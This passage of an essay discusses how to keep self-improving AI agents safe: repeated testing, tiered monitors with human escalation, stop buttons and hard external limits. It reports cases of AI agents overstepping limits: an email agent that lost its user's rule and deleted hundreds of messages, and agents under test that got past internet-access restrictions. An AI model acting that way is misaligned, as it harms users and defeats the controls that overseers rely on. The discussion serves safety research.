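A self-improving system that keeps proposing changes until one passes has many chances to get an unsafe version through testing by luck. The tester can compensate by requiring more test runs without a failure as the number of versions grows.

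A larger difficulty is that some systems don't have separate versions to test. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a software problem. An agent that takes notes changes a little with every conversation, and if 10,000 customers each have one, there are soon 10,000 different agents. The company can test a sample of them, but the sample may miss an agent that has learned the wrong lesson from one refund.

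Sheth and colleagues also want benchmarks that become harder as a system becomes more capable, and testers who attack the whole process by which the system changes instead of a single model. This seems right, although changing the tests makes it harder to compare a system's safety from year to year.

### Watching the system in use

Monitoring doesn't require anyone to predict a system's behaviour or notice when it has become a new version. It also benefits from learnability, because someone who keeps following a system should predict its next product better than an inspector who left after deployment, at least for the features they have been trying to predict. Sheth and her co-authors suggest using cheap automatic monitors for everything and passing suspicious cases to more capable and expensive ones, with people making the hardest decisions.

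Monitoring may detect harm only after it has started. Yue was watching her agent and still lost hundreds of emails. Monitoring therefore needs a stop button that works faster than the agent does, and some way of undoing the damage. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive lets researchers go back to an earlier agent, but restoring an earlier version of an email assistant won't recover the messages a later version deleted.

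Monitoring also reveals only what the system happens to do. Superhuman Go programs kept producing strategies that experts could learn from, but Hughes and colleagues note that an automated search later found ways to beat such programs that were simple enough for amateurs to learn. Years of watching the programs play had not revealed this weakness. The same could happen with an open-ended system, so observers need to search for failures as well as wait for them to appear.

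### Limits on what may change

The remaining option is to restrict the system so that its changes can do less harm. If an outside limit guarantees that no product can do more harm than $\epsilon$, then $R_t \le \epsilon$ for every product at every time, however badly the observer predicts the system. This is the one case in which a company could declare a changing system safe at deployment without knowing how it will change.

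A refund agent is a good candidate for being declared safe at deployment. If the payment system blocks refunds beyond $500 a day, and the company can afford to lose that much, it doesn't matter whether the agent learns a bad lesson at round 60. Yue had put her rule in the agent's memory, which could change. If her email program had instead required her approval for every deletion, the agent could have lost her instruction without deleting anything she hadn't approved.

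The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could rewrite their own code, but they couldn't retrain their language model or alter the process that chose which agents to develop further. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems might include a permanent part that can evaluate and halt the rest. They also list letting the system modify the selection process and its own training as future work, so researchers may not keep these limits for long.

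Limits on a system have to hold even when the system acts to get around them. In 2026, agents under test got past restrictions on their internet access, and a system that keeps developing new behaviour has more chances to find a gap. A limit on an agent's access is easier to check than a limit on its behaviour. Sheth and colleagues propose capping how much each product may differ from the previous one, but fifty small changes can still add up to a large difference from the tested version. Capping the difference from the tested version instead would prevent this, but it would also stop the system from ever changing much.

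External limits, such as denying a system internet access or a budget, are least useful when its output is dangerous information. A system that designs new medicines can still cause great harm if it describes a poison and somebody makes it. The developer can require experts to check every design before it leaves the laboratory. The experts would then judge each design separately without certifying the system as a whole, and the laboratory could release designs only as fast as the experts could understand them.
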